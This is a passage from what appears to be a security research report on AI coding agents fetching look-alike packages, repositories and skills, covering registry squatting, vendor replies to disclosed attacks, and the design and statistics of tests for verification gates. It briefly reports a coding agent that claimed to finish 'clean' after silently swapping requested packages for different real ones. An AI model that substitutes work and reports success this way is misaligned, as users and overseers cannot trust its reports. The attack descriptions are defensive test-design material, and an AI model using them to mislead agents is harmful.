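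Reserving a group of names is harder in an old registry. *PEP 752* proposes letting organizations reserve a package-name prefix on PyPI. In discussion, one participant objected that outsiders already have packages with such names, so the prefix "doesn't actually promise anything about the package." Another replied that a reservation would at least stop outsiders from adding more, and that PyPI could label the existing ones.

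Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, ties names to web domains and requires publishers to prove they control the domain, but only when they first register the name. According to *package management namespaces* (2026), the security company Oversecured examined 33,938 of these domains in January 2024 and found that 6,170 of them, about 18%, had expired or were for sale. Anyone who bought one could have published new versions under the existing name, so a platform that verifies domains has to keep verifying them after registration.

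### How the companies replied

Spira and colleagues reported their findings to the companies involved and published the answers, which all date from 2026:

| Company | Date | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4 February | Not a security flaw in GitHub; the risk comes from the behaviour of models and agents |
| Cursor | 23 March | Not eligible for a reward, because the programme excludes requests to clone untrusted repositories |
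| Google | 22 April | Passed to the product team, which will decide whether to fix it |
| OpenAI | 6 May | Out of scope unless it has a further, verifiable effect on the security of a covered service |
| Anthropic | 7 May | Out of scope, because it concerns invented names in other companies' applications |
| ClawHub | 16 May | A supply-chain risk; considering several changes |

Most of these are answers from bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. "Out of scope" means the report doesn't qualify under the programme's rules, not that the company considers the attack harmless. Still, the replies show how an attack can be left with no company taking responsibility for it. GitHub placed responsibility on the agents, Anthropic placed it on the applications, and OpenClaw wrote that its security model doesn't cover what happens after a trusted user installs a malicious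 skill. Cline's developers were more receptive and said they would consider warnings or other safeguards.

OpenClaw has since added the owner's name to its install command. Its documentation also describes a check before each download of a community skill, which refuses releases that ClawHub has classified as malicious or blocked. If a release only needs review, OpenClaw prints a link to the security report and continues. The check concerns safety, not identity, so a harmless copy of someone else's skill would pass. An auditor should also find out which install command an agent uses, because the one documented for OpenClaw's separate ClawHub tool takes only a slug.

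Registries don't always enforce the rules in their documentation. OpenClaw's *Using ClawHub* states that only the @openclaw account can publish packages in the @openclaw scope. But eSecurity Planet's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* reports that researchers found 23 plugins published under @openclaw and @clawhub by unrelated accounts, all able to run code. ClawHub has since changed how it reserves official scopes, according to OffSeq's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*. A gate should look up the account that published a package, even when the registry's documentation says the scope identifies the publisher.

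### A fair test of a check

Testing whether a gate works requires giving agents the same requests with and without it, while look-alikes compete with the genuine projects. The clone experiments described earlier did not combine this comparison with competing look-alikes.

The tester first needs a set of projects, some newer than the model's training data and some older, with obscure projects in both groups. The set should also include projects that share a name and projects without a website, because a gate is most likely to refuse something genuine in those cases. For each project, the tester makes a harmless copy under a plausible wrong address and adds it to the search results the agent sees. A local server can supply both the altered results and the copies, so that nobody outside the test can download them. The position of the copy should vary, because an agent that always takes the first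 result would otherwise pass every trial or fail every trial.

Next, a random draw assigns each request to one of three groups. The first has no check, the second has only an instruction to verify the source, and the third has the gate. Random assignment matters because agents that choose to search may be handling different kinds of requests than agents that don't. The model, the application and the range of wordings must be the same in every group.

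Test results should come from logs of what the agent downloaded, not from its own account. The test must count at least correct fetches, wrong fetches, false blocks and questions to the user. Counting only wrong fetches or only false blocks can make a useless gate look excellent, because a gate that refuses everything has no wrong fetches and one that asks about everything has no false blocks. If the test includes human approval, real users must answer the questions, and some of the questions must involve look-alike resources.

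A small test by Raj and Sahu shows why success needs to be defined carefully. They asked their coding agent for ten packages that didn't exist, and it "finished clean" in six cases, each time replacing the requested package with a real one, such as pdfplumber or networkx. Substituting a real package avoids an invented name, but it doesn't show that the user got a suitable package.

Names can also change status while a test is running. Churilov corrected an earlier version of the package study because it compared models' answers with an old list, which missed packages registered since. The corrected version stores each registry reply with its arrival time, so others can see which packages existed when the model answered.

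### How many runs are enough

An agent that makes no wrong fetches in 20 runs may still be unsafe. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 20 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. A gate that fails one time in seven would therefore pass such a test about 5% of the time. The same calculation gives these limits for longer tests:

| Runs, all without a failure | Highest true failure rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
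|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

These are one-sided limits. The two-sided interval that many papers report would reach 17% for 20 runs.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs on one project mostly aren't. Bagmar and Saraf ran 72 combinations of an attack and an agent ten times each, and in 56 of them all ten runs had the same outcome. Twenty clean runs on harborlight are strong evidence about that project but weak evidence about others, so it is better to test 60 projects once each than three projects 20 times each.

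Comparing two checks takes more requests than showing that one check has an effect. Cursor CLI still gave a wrong address in 6.6% of the runs in which it searched. A tester would need about 300 independent requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a gate reduces this to 2%. If the gate reduced errors from 30% to 5%, about 35 would be enough. The test needs just as many genuine projects, because the limits in the table also apply to false blocks.

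Published experiments cover parts of this design. Bagmar and Saraf come closest, with real coding agents, harmless control projects and results based on what was on the machine at the end of each run. But they planted their attacks in a project's setup files, not in search results, and they tried their gate on known attacks without randomly assigning requests to it. Their control projects produced no false alarms, but they had only a few. They also ran Opus 4.8 on identical files in two applications. It caught a package from an untrusted local registry in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. A model's test result therefore applies only to the application it was tested in.

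*Standing, Not Truth* comes close in another respect, because it paired each genuine package with a direct competitor and covered four registries. An experimenter could combine the two approaches by placing such pairs in search results, running the agents with and without a gate, and checking what they downloaded.
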